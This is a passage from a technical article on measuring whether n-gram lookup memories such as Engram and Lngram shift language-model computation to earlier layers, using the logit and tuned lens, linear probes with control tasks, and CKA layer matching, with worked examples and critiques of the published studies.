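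They also looked for bias by averaging the probability of each token over a large body of text. At most layers of GPT-Neo, these averages differed from those of the final layer by about 4 to 5 bits of KL. The same measure between the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family was 0.0068 bits. A layer's average divergence can't be smaller than its bias, so at least 4 to 5 bits of GPT-Neo's curve reflected a preference for the wrong tokens regardless of the text.

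The bias may arise because later layers add updates whose average is far from zero, and the lens drops that average along with everything else those layers add. A few entries of the hidden state can also take extreme values in some layers but not others, and the way hidden states encode information drifts gradually with depth.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed to deal with these problems, puts a small trained map in front of the normalisation and the head:

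tuned lens scores = W · Norm(A·h + b)

The vector b supplies the missing average, and the matrix A converts the layer's format into that of the last layer. Each layer has its own A and b. Training adjusts only A and b to minimise KL(final ‖ lens). Because the target is the network's own final prediction, not the true next token, training does not push the map to learn facts that the network lacks.

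The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better across the models tested. A trained map might still use features that the network ignores. One test of this removed the directions in the network's hidden state that most affected the tuned lens. Removing them also tended to have a disproportionately large effect on the network's output, so the lens and the network rely at least partly on the same features. For a model with four streams, the map could take all four, joined end to end, as input and learn how much weight to give each.

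### Three memories, three sets of curves

For Engram, Cheng and colleagues used the plain logit lens. They report that divergence is systematically smaller in Engram-27B and Engram-40B than in the baseline, and that the gap is largest in the early blocks. The logit lens is least reliable in those blocks. They present the result as a graph, without numerical values or any measure of spread across training runs.

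Zheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in May 2026 with Lngram, whose memory addresses come from hidden states instead of tokens. Their networks have 24 layers, with the memory in layers 2 and 12. The divergence was higher than the baseline's at layer 1, but it then fell faster and stayed lower through most of the middle and later layers. They take this as evidence that the memory does more than correct the output at the end, and the timing of the drop supports this.

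The poor start is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues call it an adaptation phase and explain in their caption that the memory has not yet entered the network at the shallowest layer. The memory therefore cannot have changed that layer's prediction directly, so training must have changed the layer itself. One plausible reason is that Lngram computes its first addresses from this layer's output. The layer may have learned to produce output that gives good addresses but looks less like a prediction. If so, even a real division of labour between layers and memory can raise the curve.

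The third study is much less favourable. In *V-LUMEN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a memory for models that take images as well as text. The memory looks up vectors using codes for image patches. They added it at layers 2 and 8 of Qwen3-VL-2B, froze the model's original weights, and compared versions with and without the memory. Both versions also had a small trainable adapter.

They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their mean. It is symmetric and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), when the two distributions have no tokens in common. Both versions stayed at this maximum up to layer 18 on both tests, so the measure could not show a difference between them there, even though the memory had been adding to the hidden states since layer 2. The early layers may still have made progress that the output head can't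 read.

From layer 19 to layer 26, the average divergence was 0.036 lower with the memory on VisRes, a visual reasoning test, and 0.004 lower on MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images. These differences are about 5% and 0.6% of the maximum. Each appeared in only two of three training seeds and was within one standard deviation across seeds. Choi and colleagues chose these two tests from those where the memory improved the final score, so randomly chosen tests might have shown smaller differences. They describe the result as a tendency.

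This only weakly supports Engram's result, but it does not refute it. The layers of Qwen3-VL-2B had finished training before the memory was added and, apart from the adapter, could not adjust to it, whereas Engram's layers were trained together with their table. Choi and colleagues' more useful contribution is their method, because they report variation across seeds and check each layer's top guess against the correct answer. On VisRes, the version with the memory was more accurate by 7.4 percentage points at layer 19 and 4.4 at layer 20, again in two of three seeds. At the final layer, its lead was 1.5 points.

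### What becomes of early guesses

A prediction can move towards the final one without containing much of the answer. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to track the top guess across the layers of four open models as they predicted the next token in Wikipedia articles. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of top guesses were among the ten most common tokens, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with about a third of its final predictions.

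Across the models, later layers replaced roughly 60 to 80% of these early top guesses. They almost always replaced a first-layer guess that was outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers rely on general word frequencies because they have little context to use. This is the best strategy for a layer with no other information. If a layer had to give the same prediction everywhere, the prediction with the lowest average KL would be the average of all the final predictions, which gives most of its probability to common words.

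With the plain logit lens, by contrast, most top guesses in the same early layers were rare tokens, probably because that lens decodes those layers badly. To test whether the tuned lens was creating the preference for common words, Gupta and colleagues trained a new tuned lens in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less. "The" was still the second most frequent top guess in the early layers, so the preference seems to come from the hidden states.

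They also found that some kinds of token settle much earlier than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners first became the top guess at around layer 5 on average, and content words such as nouns and verbs closer to layer 20. When Pythia answered factual questions with three-token answers, the first token became the top guess at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Later tokens needed fewer layers because the model had already produced the earlier ones, as with "City" after "New York".

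A table of short phrases can supply this kind of continuation. After "The Statue of Liberty is located in", a lookup based on the last three words retrieves the entry for "is located in", which is little help in choosing "New". After "New York", the lookup can help with "City". Adding such a memory might therefore mostly help predictions that already settled early to settle even earlier, and leave those that need many layers unchanged.

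### Writing the next token straight from the table

A table can lower the curve without completing any deeper computation. Engram adds a vector v to each of its four streams, multiplied by that stream's gate α. If the lens sums the streams, then, leaving the convolution aside, the sum gains

(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄) · v

The output head scores a token by comparing the hidden state with that token's row in W. Adding a vector that points along the row for "York" therefore directly raises the score for "York". The table is trained on next-token errors, and the residual stream connects layer 2 directly to the output head, so training can store likely continuations in the table, much like an n-gram model.

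In the New York example, this would replace the uniform guess with the word-pair guess at layer 2. The divergence would fall from 0.297 to 0.208, but only because the word-pair guess appears sooner. The later layers would still have to determine that "York" is unlikely here and overturn that guess, as they would without the table.

The memory could lower the curve with even less information. It adds a vector at every position, and the average of those vectors acts like the constant b in a tuned lens. If that average raised the probability of common words, it would correct the lens's bias in Engram but not in the baseline. Engram's early predictions would then look better even where the table contained nothing useful about the text.

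The gates that Cheng and colleagues chose to show suggest the opposite. They opened at the end of a phrase, where a memory should help identify the phrase, rather than right before the last word, where it could predict that word. The gates they didn't show could behave differently.

Direct writing would be fairly easy to detect. Researchers could apply the output head to v alone and see whether the top tokens are likely continuations of the phrase. They could also split a text's tokens into two groups by how well counts of three-word sequences predict them, and draw a separate curve for each group. If Engram's lead persists on the tokens these counts predict poorly, stored continuations can't explain it. Researchers could also mix the count-based predictions into the baseline's provisional ones. If that closes most of the gap with Engram, the curves mainly reflect phrase statistics.

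### Comparing the curves of two networks

Even without a memory, two networks' curves are hard to compare, because each network's divergence is measured against its own final output. If a network's layers wrote nothing after layer 2, its divergence would be 0 from there on. By the reasoning used in the Engram comparison, it would look very advanced, though it would have only two working layers. Hu and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which late settling means greater effective depth. This avoids that problem, but a network could then gain depth just because its intermediate predictions stayed poor for longer.

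The remedy is to score every layer of both networks against the same target, the true next token, using both accuracy and loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to that token). Engram-27B and MoE-27B end with almost the same loss, so a large difference at layer 5 would mean that most of the early lead disappears by the final layer, as it did in V-Lumen's accuracy figures. A shrinking lead would still be consistent with a gain in depth, because extra layers may also lower the final loss only slightly, but it would show how much of the lead remains at the output.

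KL also depends on sharpness, meaning how strongly a distribution concentrates on a few tokens. Suppose a second network ends with the flatter prediction (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the three-token example. A layer that gives the uniform guess is then only 0.069 away from the final prediction, compared with 0.297 in the first network. The second network's curve is lower because its final prediction is flatter.

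The divergence also depends on how sharp the provisional prediction is. Dividing the scores behind the overconfident prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) by about 3 changes it to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The tokens stay in the same order, but the divergence drops from 0.594 to 0.017. An early layer can therefore appear to make great progress when only the scale of its scores has changed.

Studies should therefore report the entropy of the final predictions, a standard measure of how spread out they are, along with the entropy of each layer's predictions. They can also fit one scaling factor per layer before computing KL, so that overconfidence alone doesn't count as distance from the final predictions. Top-guess accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but it leaves out everything ranked below first, so it is worth reporting alongside KL rather than in place of it.

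Early layers fit the output head poorly, so both networks need a tuned lens. The plain lens may favour Engram, because a vector from the table can enter the stream already in the head's format, while the baseline's early layers may hold the same information in a format the lens can't decode. Training a separate tuned lens for each network, on the same text for the same number of steps, would remove much of this advantage. If the gap then disappeared, it would mean that the baseline's early layers had held the information too. If the gap remained, it would mean that Engram's early layers contained more information useful for the final prediction, though some of it could still be stored continuations.

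The extra training takes little compute. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or roughly 66 million tokens in all. Training Engram-27B took about four thousand times as many tokens.

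## Testing what each layer encodes with trained probes

The logit lens can miss information that a hidden state already contains, such as Diana's identity at "Wales". Researchers can train a probe to detect that identity directly.

No published study of a lookup memory appears to have trained probes layer by layer. Cheng and colleagues relied on the logit lens and CKA, as did Zheng and colleagues, who also tried removing a layer. Cheng and colleagues already had most of what they would need to train a probe, because they computed their CKA scores from hidden states at the last token of named entities in Few-NERD, a dataset that labels each entity's type.

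### One probe per layer

To train a probe, researchers run the network over many texts and save the hidden state h at a chosen token after every layer. They label each text with the information they are looking for, such as which of fifty people it names. The network's own weights stay fixed. For each layer, training fits a separate matrix A and vector b:

class probabilities = softmax(A·h + b)

Researchers test each layer's probe on texts left out of training and plot its accuracy by layer. High accuracy means that a linear map can recover the information from the layer's hidden state. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the layer may hold the information in a form that a linear map can't read.

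Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, hid a number in 16,000 tokens of filler text and asked for it at the end. They trained probes on the last token to pick the number out of eight candidates, so guessing would give 12.5% accuracy. In a standard 18-layer transformer, accuracy stayed below 20% through layer 8 (they count from 0). It reached 47.7% at layer 9 and 95.3% at layer 10, then fell steadily to 74.9% at the last layer. They suggest that later layers mix the number with other information, which makes it harder to separate out. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports a peak before the last layer in all 42 combinations of model and task, usually between one third and two thirds of the way through the layers.

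### From two curves to a layer shift

The matched depth of a layer in the network with the added module is the depth at which probe accuracy in the baseline first reaches that layer's probe accuracy. The table gives invented probe accuracies, in percent, for two 8-layer networks.

| Layer | Entity, baseline | Entity, with memory | Two-step fact, baseline | Two-step fact, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
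| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 35 | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 50 | 75 | 10 | 15 |
| 5 | 65 | 80 | 20 | 30 |
| 6 | 75 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| 7 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 65 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

At layer 3, the probe on the network with a memory identifies 70% of the entities. The baseline reaches 65% at layer 5 and 75% at layer 6, so it would reach 70% at about layer 5.5. The layer shift is 5.5 − 3 = 2.5. For the two-step fact, the probe at layer 5 of the memory network scores 30%. The baseline would reach that score at about layer 5.5, so the shift is only 0.5.

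Matching layers works only while the baseline's curve is rising, because once both entity curves level off at 80%, any layer matches any other. Jiang (2026) describes this problem in *Refit the Probe*, which studied small models trained to count nested brackets. Probes scored 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer changed with the random seed. Jiang therefore takes the shallowest layer that scores within half a point of the maximum.

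Curves that peak at different heights are harder to compare. Qiao and colleagues also probed six hybrid networks, including one in which every second layer attends only to the last 128 tokens. At layer 7, this hybrid scored 39.2%, which the standard transformer reached at about layer 8.7, for a shift of +1.7. The hybrid peaked at 85.0% at layer 13, which the standard transformer reached at about layer 9.8, for a shift of −3.2. Whether the hybrid is ahead or behind therefore depends on the accuracy chosen, and a study that reports one shift without the full curves could support either conclusion.

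### Older measures of where information sits

Earlier studies condensed each curve into one number. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, did this for BERT, an early transformer, in versions with 12 and 24 layers. They let a single probe read a weighted sum of all the layers and learn the weights s(ℓ) itself. The average layer under those weights is the centre of gravity:

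centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available, then

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

where the sums start at layer 1. Suppose such probes gave the invented entity curves, with 10% accuracy before layer 1 as well. The expected layer would be 4.2 for the baseline and 2.6 with the memory.

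By both measures, parts of speech came earliest in BERT, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and last which expressions refer to the same thing. But the measures pointed to different layers. In the 24-layer model, most improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think shallow cues are enough to resolve the easy cases early. They also found that tasks came at about the same relative position in both versions of BERT, which fits what Csordás and colleagues found for a shallow and a deep Qwen model.

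Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, showed that the order in which BERT's layers appear to handle different tasks depends heavily on the test examples. Labels that link distant words need higher layers, so by changing the mix of distances in the test data, they could put seven tasks in 196 different orders. With one mix, grammatical links between words appeared to need higher layers than entity labels, although they needed lower layers at every fixed distance.

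Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured individual examples instead of whole tasks. At each layer of an image classifier, they labelled an image by a vote among the 30 training images with the most similar hidden states. An image's prediction depth is the first layer where the vote matches the network's final answer and continues to match it at every later layer. Confusing or mislabelled images had greater depths, and an image's depth was similar across random seeds and related architectures.

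Nearest-neighbour probes suit images better than facts inside a text. When Qiao and colleagues tried one on the hidden number, it scored 13.8% at the layer where the linear probe scored 95.3%. Neighbour voting works only if the information being probed largely determines how similar hidden states are overall, and one number in a long text has too little effect on that similarity.

### What to probe for

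The effect of a lookup should depend on the kind of information being probed. A probe should be able to read the identity of a two- or three-token name much earlier than in the baseline, because the table can supply it at layer 2, while the baseline has to assemble it from the separate tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) probed names of places and historical figures, and notes that in one of its two models, 97% of them spanned more than one token.

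The table can't access a number hidden thousands of tokens earlier, so that number should move much less. It could still move a little if lookup frees attention for distant text, as Cheng and colleagues expect.

Two-step facts, such as the capital of the country where a named person was born, can shift to earlier layers by as much as the name does if every later step shifts with it. They will shift less if a later step also has to wait for something the table can't supply. If they don't shift at all, that would count against the depth explanation for Engram's reasoning gains, because it would mean that identifying the person earlier does not let the steps that depend on it happen earlier.

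If all three kinds of information moved by the same number of layers, local lookup could not be the direct cause. The modified network might instead be better trained, or it might hold everything in a form that suits linear probes. A fair comparison of the three must account for distance, for the reason Slobodkin and colleagues found. It should also group names by length, because a three-token lookup can't cover a five-token name.

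Some evidence suggests that probes can follow successive steps. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes a three-layer transformer trained on sentences from a three-level grammar. In one version of the training, each stage of inference became readable after the corresponding layer. Jiang's results show why comparing architectures requires more than one probe target. On a task that tracks whether a count is odd or even, probe accuracy rose layer by layer in the transformer but stayed low until the last layer in Mamba, a recurrent design. On nested brackets, probe accuracy was 100% from the transformer's first layer and rose gradually in Mamba.

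The closest published comparison involving a memory is in *Persistent Recurrent Memory Between Transformer Layers* (2026), where the memory is a running state rather than a table. Probes had to identify which of three positions in a story a passage came from. They scored about 51% on the memory's state and 33%, which is chance, on a standard model's hidden states. But they scored 49% on a third model that had an extra training objective and no memory. Most of the memory's apparent benefit may therefore have come from how the model was trained.

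A probe study could also check the Engram paper's finding that layer 5 of its model matches about layer 12 of the baseline, MoE-27B. Busigin and Pinter found that models join word fragments mostly between 6% and 30% of the way through their layers, which would be layers 2 to 9 of 30. If MoE-27B has also identified most phrases by layer 9, its identity curve is already flat at layer 12, and the match must reflect something besides identity. Names may take longer to assemble than ordinary words, so this needs measuring.

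### Whether the probe does the work itself

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may learn the task from its training examples. Suppose a probe predicts the country where a landmark stands. If the hidden state only distinguishes "Eiffel Tower" from other phrases, the probe can learn that this phrase goes with France, even if the network never connects the two. A lookup memory increases this risk because its vectors make phrases easy to tell apart.

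*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe learns by itself. It gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Only the probe can learn these labels, because they are random. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one, and tests it on parts of speech in ELMo, an older language model.

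| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 on the random one, which is a good argument for limiting a probe's capacity. Researchers still disagree about this, with some recommending simple probes and others the most accurate one available (*Model Internals Speak Volumes*, 2026).

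Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. Engram's early layers could gain an advantage over the baseline's in the same way.

However, control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a randomly initialised network. For a lookup memory, this means a probe trained on one random label per phrase in effect measures phrase identity. Subtracting its score makes sense when the target is a fact about the entity, but would remove the signal of interest when the target is identity. For facts, researchers can also train the probe on some entities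 and test it on others, so that memorising phrases doesn't help.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises another objection to random labels. Unlike in real language, they make a word like "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that avoids this problem. Its probes might have relied on a hidden state's position in the text, so it shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes outperformed their shuffled-label versions.

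The same control would work with phrases instead of positions. "Princess of Wales" meant Diana in the 1980s and has meant Catherine since 2022, but Engram's table returns one vector for both. If researchers label each occurrence of the phrase with the woman's name and then shuffle the labels, a probe can learn only how common each name is. Any extra accuracy from a probe trained on the correct labels must come from context, provided the woman's own name is outside Engram's twelve-token window.

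A classifier trained only on the text is another useful baseline. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), probes that tracked whether files were locked scored 0.79 on average, while a classifier that counted words in the visible text scored 0.77. For Engram, a classifier that sees only the last three tokens would show how well a lookup could do without the network.

### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

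Even a selective probe shows only that information is available. With a lookup memory, that may mean very little, because the table's vector for "Princess of Wales" goes straight into the residual stream at layer 2. A probe should succeed there whether or not any later layer uses the vector. The unused memory in the Metis-1.6 models barely changed the residual stream, but a probe might still detect such a small component by magnifying it.

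Probing would be more informative at positions where the table can't deliver the identity. If a later sentence refers to Diana as "she" more than twelve tokens after her name, only attention can bring her identity to that position. If a probe can read her identity there several layers earlier than in the baseline, the network has at least passed the information on.

Another approach is to remove the information and see whether predictions suffer. The usual method deletes the direction w that the probe found, where w has length 1:

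new h = h − (h·w)·w

Jiang showed that this deletion does not remove the information. In one model, a new probe trained after the deletion scored 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before. The network had also encoded the information along other directions, so a small drop in the network's performance did not mean that it ignored the information.

Jiang therefore repeated the deletion, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe could beat guessing or 100 directions had been deleted. On odd-or-even counting and a similar tracking task, deleting one direction had reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while deleting equally many random directions removed at most 4%. Two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% on the counting task, although in most of those runs a probe could still recover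 some of the information. Any of the models may still encode some of the information nonlinearly.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where the model relies most on the probed information. In a 12-layer model trained on brackets, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction hurt performance most at layer 7.

Erasing a phrase's identity is more complicated in Engram because its second module looks up the same phrase again at layer 15, which would restore an identity erased at layer 3. The erasure therefore has to continue past layer 15, or the second module has to be off. With that precaution, researchers could erase phrase identity at layer 3 in both networks and test them on questions about the entity. If accuracy fell more in Engram-27B than in MoE-27B, that would be evidence that Engram's later layers rely on an identity that the baseline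 is still assembling.

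## Matching the layers of two networks by similarity

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two layers arrange a set of inputs. It can match layers across networks even when nobody knows what those layers encode, whereas training a probe requires researchers to decide in advance what information to look for. Cheng and colleagues used CKA for their second measurement, which gave the shift of about seven layers.

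### How CKA compares two layers

Separately trained networks don't share coordinates, so the hundredth number in one network's hidden state generally has nothing to do with the hundredth number in the other's. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by measuring how similar inputs are to each other within each layer, then comparing those similarities across layers. For example, if one layer places "Diana" close to "Charles" and far from "Paris", the comparison tests whether the other layer does the same.

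The calculation starts by running the same n inputs through both networks and saving one hidden state per input at each of the two layers. Centring then subtracts each layer's average hidden state from all its hidden states. Without it, a large component common to every input would make all pairs look similar. The dot product of two centred states measures how similar the layer's representations of those two inputs are. Computing it for every pair gives an n-by-n matrix for each layer, K for one and L for the other. K and L are the same size even if the two networks' hidden states differ in length.

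The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results:

HSIC(K, L) = Σ K(a, b) · L(a, b) / (n − 1)²

The sum runs over all pairs of inputs a and b. It is large when pairs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. Because it also grows with the size of the hidden states, CKA divides by each layer's HSIC with itself:

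CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

The result lies between 0 and 1. A case with three inputs is small enough to work by hand. Suppose three layers have these hidden states after centring:

| Input | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diana" | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| "Charles" | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| "Paris" | −2 | −1 | (−2, 0) |

Layer A groups the two people together, and layer B groups Charles with Paris. The dot products are:

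| Pair | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diana, Diana | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Charles, Charles | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris, Paris | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Diana, Charles | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Diana, Paris | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Charles, Paris | −2 | 1 | −2 |

Each pair of different inputs counts twice because the matrix contains it in both orders. For A and B, the products add up to 4 + 1 + 4 + 2 · (−2 + 4 − 2) = 9. The sum is 36 for A with itself and also for B with itself. The factor (n − 1)² cancels, so CKA is 9/√(36 · 36) = 0.25. For A and C, the sum is 36, and the sum for C with itself is 40, so CKA is 36/√(36 · 40) = 0.95.

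CKA stays the same when a layer's hidden states are all rotated or all scaled by the same factor. Swapping the two numbers in every hidden state of layer C, for example, leaves all the dot products unchanged. Making every hidden state ten times longer multiplies all the dot products by 100, but the division cancels that factor. A useful comparison needs both properties because two networks can store the same information along different directions or at different sizes.

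Stretching a single direction does change the score. If the second number in each of layer C's hidden states were ten times larger, the contrast between Diana and Charles would dominate, and the similarity to layer A would fall from 0.95 to 0.03. Kornblith and colleagues proved that measures that also ignore such stretching can't tell layers apart when the hidden states contain at least as many independent numbers as there are inputs. Engram's hidden states have 2,560 numbers, so such a measure would need well over 2,560 entities.

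CKA avoids that problem by giving more weight to directions along which the inputs vary more. As a result, two layers can get a high score even when they differ in the information that a phrase memory supplies. Layers A and C score 0.95 because both mainly separate people from cities, even though C can distinguish Diana from Charles and A can't.

Kornblith and colleagues saw a similar concentration in image classifiers. Networks trained from different starting weights were similar mostly along their few largest directions. The next-to-last layer had about ten of these, as many as there were image classes. On a set of named entities, the largest directions might separate people, places and organisations. If so, a match between layers would mostly show that both layers sort entities into the same types. Recomputing CKA on people alone would test whether the layers also represent individual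 people similarly.

### From 900 scores to one number per layer

Cheng and colleagues compared every layer of Engram with every layer of the baseline, using hidden states at the ends of named entities in Few-NERD. This gave a matrix of 900 similarity scores. They computed the scores in small batches with an unbiased estimator of HSIC, because the ordinary formula tends to give values that are too high on small samples. As with the logit lens, they don't say how they merged the four residual streams.

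To summarise the matrix, they introduced the soft alignment index. If S(i, j) is the similarity between layer i of the baseline and layer j of Engram, then

a(j) = Σ i · S(i, j) / Σ S(i, j)

where both sums cover only the k baseline layers most similar to layer j. They set k to 5 to keep layers of low similarity from adding noise. For example, if the best matches for a layer were layers 10 to 14, with similarities of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, its index would be 12.

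The five highest similarities are often close together, so the index is usually near the plain average of the five layer numbers. It therefore depends much more on which layers are in the top five than on their exact similarities. The index also doesn't show how similar the matched layers are. Halving all five similarities would leave the index at 12, so a study should report the similarities as well.

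Cheng and colleagues found that a(j) was greater than j for a wide range of layers. They give one numerical example, the match between layers 5 and 12, and show the other results only in heatmaps.

A lookup should help most at the ends of named entities, so they are a sensible place to test whether it replaces phrase assembly. But the shift of seven layers found there applies only to the ends of names. At a word like "because", or in the middle of a calculation, there may be no stored phrase that helps, and the shift could be close to zero. Those tokens matter too, since the claim about depth is meant to explain better reasoning.

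Repeating the measurement on randomly chosen tokens would show how general the shift is. Single-token names would be another useful comparison, because the baseline has no fragments to join in them. If they shifted as much as three-token names, that would be evidence against the explanation based on phrase assembly.

### Lngram and X-GRAM

Zheng and colleagues applied the same index to Lngram and found a positive layer shift for most layers. The shift was clearest in the middle of the 24-layer network, where it was about two to three for several layers. In describing the analysis, they don't give k or name the inputs, though they mention that some settings follow Engram's.

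This is about 8 to 13% of the network's layers, compared with 23% for Engram's layer 5. The two studies differ in model size, training data and how the memory computes its addresses, so the gap doesn't show that one memory saves more work than the other. *Memory Grafting* (2026) reports that a memory made models' layers more similar to deep layers of a separate, larger model.

X-GRAM is a memory that looks up a vector for each single token and uses short convolutions to combine neighbouring vectors. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) also discuss effective depth in *Beyond N-gram*, but they compared layers within each model. They calculated the cosine similarity between the hidden state at each layer and the hidden state at the same model's initial layer for a baseline, for a model that adds the single-token vectors directly, and for X-GRAM. Similarity fell with depth in all three, but stayed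 substantially higher in X-GRAM than in the model that adds the vectors directly. Chen and colleagues suggest that X-GRAM's hidden states are ready for prediction earlier.

This comparison can't give a layer shift, because it never matches X-GRAM's layers with the baseline's. High similarity to the initial layer also isn't a sign of progress, since a network whose layers added nothing to their input would score 1 at every depth. A simpler explanation for the similarity is that X-GRAM adds information about the current token at many layers, which keeps that token's identity prominent. Chen and colleagues describe the result in their figure caption as stronger token identity across depth. Stronger token identity may well be useful, but it isn't evidence that early layers resemble later ones.

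### What the index gives when nothing has moved

An artificial case with a known answer helps to show how far the index can be trusted. Take two identical 30-layer networks in which similarity falls steadily with distance:

S(i, j) = 1 − 0.05 · |i − j|

Every layer should get its own number. But layer 1 has no neighbours below it, so its five best matches are layers 1 to 5, with similarities from 1 down to 0.80. Its index is

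(1 · 1 + 2 · 0.95 + 3 · 0.90 + 4 · 0.85 + 5 · 0.80) / 4.5 = 2.89

The same calculation for other layers gives:

| Layer | Index | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.89 | +1.89 |
| 2 | 2.94 | +0.94 |
| 3 to 28 | own number | 0 |
| 29 | 28.06 | −0.94 |
| 30 | 28.11 | −1.89 |

The index produces a spurious positive shift at the bottom of the network and a negative one at the top. Layers 3 to 28 have two neighbours on each side, so the errors cancel. This edge effect therefore can't shift layer 5 to layer 12. It also can't produce Lngram's shifts in the middle of the network unless k was much larger than 5.

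If similarity falls unevenly, the index can be wrong at any layer. Suppose layer 5 is most similar to itself, but similarity drops quickly towards lower layers and slowly towards higher ones. Its five best matches could then be layers 5 to 9, which would give an index of about 7. With k = 5, this unevenness can raise the index by up to two layers, as long as similarity keeps falling with distance in each direction. That is well short of Engram's seven layers but close to the two to three that Zheng and colleagues found.

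If many layers of the baseline are nearly indistinguishable, the index can show a shift of seven layers even when the second network is no further ahead. Suppose layers 5 to 19 of a baseline are almost alike, and layer 5 of the second network resembles all fifteen about equally. Tiny differences then decide which five layers rank as the most similar. Five layers drawn at random from this range average 12 in expectation, and most draws average within about two layers of that. The index would therefore match layer 5 to roughly layer 12.

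Such plateaus exist in real networks. Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers, and found that more than half the network closely resembled the last layer. When they trained a classifier on each layer's output, accuracy stopped rising before the network's halfway point. Representations in language models are also likely to change gradually from layer to layer, because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream.

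A complete plateau in MoE-27B is unlikely, however. It would give every Engram layer from 5 to 19 a score of about 12, so layer 19 would have a shift of minus seven. The heatmaps would also show a square block, whereas Cheng and colleagues describe a diagonal band that has moved upwards. A partial plateau is harder to rule out, because if layers 5 to 19 differed slightly but systematically, the band could still be diagonal while the index exaggerated the shift at its lower end.

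### Comparing the baseline with itself and with a second seed

Researchers can check whether the baseline has such a plateau by comparing it with itself and calculating the index in the same way. Each layer has a CKA of exactly 1 with itself, so the single best match is always correct, but the index can still be wrong. In the hypothetical baseline, layer 5 would match itself first, and its other four matches would come from layers 6 to 19, whose average is 12.5. The index would be about (5 + 4 · 12.5)/5 = 11, which is six layers too high.

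Comparing the baseline with a second seed removes the guaranteed match. The next table gives the approximate index for layer 5 in each comparison.

| Network compared with the baseline | If similarity falls steadily | If layers 5 to 19 are almost alike |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline itself | 5 | 11 |
| Second seed | 5 | 12 |
| Memory network with no head start | 5 | 12 |
| Memory network seven layers ahead | 12 | 12 |

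An index of 12 is strong evidence that the layers have moved when similarity falls steadily, but it is no evidence on a plateau, where the other three comparisons also give an index close to 12. The useful figure is the difference between the memory network's index and the second seed's index at the same layer.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a similar check for similarity measures, that each layer's best match in a copy of the network trained from a different random seed should be the layer at the same position. In ten image classifiers with ten layers each, CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression found it 45.4% of the time, and several older measures 15% or less. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) compared layers both within and between five 18-layer image classifiers. On average, each layer was most similar to the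 layer at the same position, both within its own network and in a network with a different initialisation.

These results make it less likely that CKA matches layers arbitrarily, but they don't show that its matches are reliable for Engram. Kornblith and colleagues also tested transformers, where CKA had no such large advantage over the other measures. More importantly, both studies evaluated the single best match. A layer can have the right best match by a tiny margin while its other four matches are spread across layers with nearly equal similarity, which would distort the index. Reporting the best match next to the index would reveal such cases.

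The Engram paper lacks both a second seed and a self-comparison. Its three appendices cover the models' settings, benchmark scores during training, and the tokens that the compressed vocabulary merges. Cheng and colleagues could have made a self-comparison using only hidden states they had already computed.

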